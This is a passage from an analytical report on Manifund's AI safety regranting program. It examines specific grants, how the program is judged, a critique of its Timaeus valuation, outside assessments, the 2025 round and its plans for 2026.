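Another of Richardson's favorites was *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech's proposal to update a survey of every active project in AI safety. Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic update, $13,000 for more checking, or $17,000 to add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers. Nanda gave $8,000 and Kidd $1,000. Nanda thought the review was useful to newcomers mainly as a list of topics and links. He wasn't convinced that much had changed since 2023, and he expected readers to catch most of the errors in a cheap version, so he paid only for the basic update.

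Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 after one of its grantmakers, Matt Putz, read about the project in a post by Chen. Other donors gave $12,000 through Manifund's site, and at one point Leech asked people to stop sending money. The review came out in December 2024 and received about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the 2023 edition. Leech's team never made the report for policymakers, and the spare money went toward the 2025 edition.

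Richardson said he would have endorsed the grant even if he had known the result in advance, though he acknowledged that Nanda was less optimistic about it. Richardson valued the first payments because they came quickly and drew in other funders. The grant was quick, but Putz pointed out that the review would have qualified for one of Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals. Leech might therefore have found the money without a regrantor, if he had known to apply.

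## How the program has been judged and what Manifund changed afterwards

Manifund judges a regrant mainly by whether the money went to a project that would otherwise have waited for funding or gone without it. When it announced its 2025 round, Manifund told regrantors that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project the regrantor finds through their own network before Open Philanthropy or another large funder has heard of it. A small recipient has raised less than $1 million, since one that has raised more probably has a fundraising team and large funders should already know about it. Fast grants suit urgent costs such as computing or travel, and Manifund said it could get money to a recipient's bank account in under a week when necessary.

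Manifund didn't want regrantors to apply this test too strictly. Open Philanthropy sometimes sees a good project but can't fund it because of the risk to its reputation, and sometimes it is wrong about a project's value.

### Chen's four warning signs

In Richardson's review, Austin Chen compared the best regrants to an angel investor's early bets on people whom others undervalue. The grants to Epoch, AI Frontiers and SaferAI looked to him more like late top-ups, which give other funders little new information. He saw four warning signs in these examples: the grant was for $100,000 or more, the recipient was established and well funded, only one regrantor contributed, and that regrantor was extremely busy.

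Chen then argued against turning any of these into a rule. Sometimes a regrantor is right to put everything into one grant, and an organization with a good record may use an extra dollar better than a new one. Most regrants come from a single regrantor anyway. Busy people are often busy because they are competent and well connected. He added that famous regrantors help Manifund raise money. This is a better reason for Manifund than for its donors, and he said he didn't want to give it too much weight.

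One of Manifund's favorite grants shows why he was cautious. In 2023, three regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, after it had raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund finds the grant less exciting because of that earlier funding, but still lists it among the program's successes.

### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's main evidence for the program is a grant from the 2023 round. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave a total of $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus. This was the team's first research funding, and it paid for a six-month test of its approach. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

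Manifund values the grant as if it had bought shares in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides:

(0.20 × $160 million) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At 53 times its original value, the regrantors' stake from one early grant would be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's $5.2 million regranting budget for all years combined.

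Manifund guessed the 20% share, which isn't obviously generous. Four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus. The other three came from the British government's AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and Manifund chose a low share because he might deserve much of the credit. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organization led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus.

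Two other choices inflate the result. Manifund counts the full $160 million grant, but according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is assured, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year, but ignores that each later sale would shrink the first investors' share. Manifund doesn't say how much was sold each year, so the table uses 20% for 2024, 2025 and 2026 as an example, which leaves early investors with about half of their original share.

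| Assumptions | Multiple | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Only the assured $108 million | 36 | $5.2 million |
| Full $160 million, with later share sales | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Assured money only, with later share sales | 18 | $2.6 million |

These are still excellent returns for an investor, but only the first row clearly supports the claim that the grant outweighs the entire program. The result also depends heavily on one funder's decision. If Manifund had applied its method to the $3.5 million that Timaeus received from Coefficient Giving in 2025, it would have valued the same stake at about $840,000.

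A bigger problem is that the amount a project raises doesn't measure its impact. The $160 million shows that Coefficient Giving has high hopes for Resolution, which only began in June 2026. Richardson gave more direct evidence. He cited Timaeus's many papers and said its central idea, that networks go through distinct phases as they train, seemed to have held up, but he said he wasn't well placed to judge the research.

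It is also unclear how much of Timaeus's success the regrants caused. Timaeus says it began planning in June 2023, two months before the regrants arrived, and Richardson thought it "probable" that the later funding would have come anyway. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the money let the team start months earlier and that the regrantors' public support probably helped it win a grant from SFF. Those benefits are valuable, but they are worth much less than a share of the credit for everything the team went on to do.

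The valuation also fits poorly with Manifund's own test, which favors grants that large funders would miss, because it gives the highest scores to projects that a large funder later supports. SaferAI, which couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, would score badly however good its work was. The valuation and the test are consistent only if a regrantor's job is to reach projects before large funders do. In the comments on Manifund's article, one reader suggested that large funders repay the small ones who funded a project first, so that regrantors would have a reason to back projects they expected Coefficient Giving to fund. No commenter challenged the figure of 53.

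Manifund chose this example after it knew the outcome. To compile its list of successes, it had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rank its past regrants in hindsight, then used the top five and the eighth. All six were first funded in the 2023 round, and only some of the later payments to ChinaTalk could belong to 2024. Manifund's best evidence is therefore about the 2023 round. This doesn't show that the 2024 grants were worse, because older grants have had longer to succeed.

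Chen makes such calculations partly because he still believes in the idea behind impact certificates, which Manifund's site was first built to trade. In *What happened to impact markets*, he hopes that demonstrations with imaginary money will convince donors that Manifund measures impact better than anyone else. The Timaeus figure illustrates that idea well, but it is a poor estimate of what the program achieved.

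### Part-time regrantors and professional grantmakers

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Most people who know a field well have noticed a few good opportunities that a foundation hasn't, while a professional with a large budget has already funded the best projects they know of. This is plausible and fits Joel Becker's experience of using his best leads first. But Manifund offers no data for it, and the argument is weaker for regrantors with larger budgets, such as Kidd, who granted well over $100,000 in the 2024 round.

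Manifund also says that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage staff. Coefficient Giving's account supports this. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 but says that staff time is its main constraint. By comparison, Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Manifund will give about $6 million through all its programs that year. Regranting can also train new grantmakers, and Manifund cites as an example Becker, who later joined METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do.

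Professional grantmakers have more practice than regrantors. Manifund acknowledged in 2025 that experienced grantmakers might use a budget more effectively, and it asks its own regrantors for only about five hours a month. Professionals may also be quicker than applicants assume. When Chen said that Open Philanthropy seemed too slow for small projects like the review of AI safety research, Matt Putz replied that his team made many grants under $100,000 and would probably have decided on that one in much less than three months. Chen had a worse experience with SFF, where Manifund waited about five months for a $90,000 grant in 2024.

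Large funders have since become faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. Regrantors probably still have an advantage with a $5,000 travel grant, but speed is a weaker argument for giving them $200,000 than it was in 2024.

### Outside opinions

Most judgments of the program come from Manifund or from people it has funded. Hoogland is one of those people, and another, the consciousness researcher Rob Long, called his 2023 grant of $7,200 "absolutely clutch". Recipients know best what the money let them do, but they are grateful and may want more funding.

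There are few independent assessments of AI safety charities. Manifund's *GiveWell for AI Safety* lists five other people or organizations working on the problem, two of which had published only their criteria. One of the five, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has given the fullest outside opinion of Manifund. Mowshowitz, who has helped SFF choose its grants, gave Manifund a "medium" confidence rating in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, his 2024 guide for donors, and again in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Even a "low" rating is praise in these guides. But the two entries on Manifund are nearly identical and don't assess any of its regrants.

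Mowshowitz thought that organizations like Manifund were reasonable choices for people making small donations without much research. He wouldn't fund them through SFF, where he could give directly to good projects, and he preferred SFF for large donations. SFF also relies on part-time advisers, so his preference doesn't show that he favors professionals over part-timers. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz described the advisers struggling with more than 200 applications in a job that is supposed to take 30 hours.

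He isn't fully independent either, because he is a Manifund regrantor, which he discloses in both guides. Manifund's site shows that he returned an early budget of $50,000 and received $20,000 around late 2024. It lists no grants from him.

Other criticism dates from the 2023 launch, before there were results to judge. One forum user predicted that Manifund's grants would do worse on average than Open Philanthropy's. One commenter on Manifund's launch announcement preferred funding projects within sizable organizations to funding tiny ones, the opposite of what Manifund later advised. Someone also suggested having one full-time person gather information for all the regrantors. Manifund was open to this but wondered what would be left for regrantors to do. Nobody seems to have made the comparison with other funders that Nuño Sempere proposed in 2023.

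### The 2025 round

Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced the first ten regrantors. The eventual 13 regrantors gave away an average of roughly $154,000 each, less than any of the three known budgets from 2024, although Nanda's budget rose.

Manifund wanted regrantors with enough time to look for projects, ideally in jobs that brought them good leads. It also wanted people from a wider range of places, fields and employers who couldn't easily get money for grants elsewhere, so it mostly avoided existing grantmakers. One exception was Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and rarely considers grants below $200,000.

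About three-quarters of the 146 resulting grants on Manifund's dashboard were for $10,000 or less, and the three best-funded projects received about a third of the money, down from roughly two-fifths in 2024. But regrantors still made large grants. Five of them gave a combined $365,000 to Forethought, a research group studying how society should handle superintelligent AI, including $200,000 from Nanda, who had invited it to apply. Becker alone gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney. The Lyptus grant has two of Chen's warning signs, but it is also the kind of early bet he wanted.

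Some money still went to well-known organizations. Four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, gave it about half of his remaining budget, though he admitted it wasn't the sort of thing he had meant to fund.

### Plans for 2026

For 2026, Manifund wants to raise at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors to start with $100,000 each and receive more if they choose grants well. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. The plan doesn't seem settled, because in its list of more than 30 people it would like to recruit, Manifund proposes $50,000 each even if it raises only $2 million.

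The biggest change is that some regrantors would spend their own money. Manifund plans to ask employees of AI companies to pay for part of their budgets, now that many of them can sell valuable shares. It also invites anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to fund a whole budget. Manifund would handle the contracts and payments, and let these regrantors support people and projects that aren't registered charities. They could also make loans and investments, and any proceeds would return to their Manifund accounts.

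People who spend their own money have a strong reason to choose carefully. But a fully self-funded regrantor is in effect a donor who uses Manifund's services and publishes their reasons, which doesn't help a donor who needs someone else's judgment. Relying on self-funded regrantors would also tie the program more closely to the fortunes of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the field's funding would be if those companies lost 80% of their value.

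Manifund links only some of its changes to what happened in earlier rounds.

| Change | Manifund's reason | Linked to earlier rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Favor small recipients (2025) | Hubinger's grants to MATS researchers were more exciting than his grant to MATS itself | Yes |
| More regrantors with smaller budgets (2025) | To spread money across more people and fields | Not directly, though Chen mentions it when discussing the warning signs |
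| Prefer regrantors with time (2025) | They need to find projects and support recipients | No |
| AI company staff pay part of their budgets (2026) | Many of the best past regrantors worked at these companies | Yes, and Manifund tried the idea in a small program first |
| More policy and advocacy experts (2026) | Past regrants leaned toward technical research | Yes |
| Invite professional grantmakers (2026) | They find projects too small or unusual for their employers | No |

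The preference for people with time fits the slow spending of 2023 and Chen's fourth warning sign, but Manifund didn't cite either when it announced the 2025 round. It has since softened that preference. In the 2026 list, Manifund still suggests five hours a month but says that very busy people can be great regrantors if their jobs bring them good opportunities.
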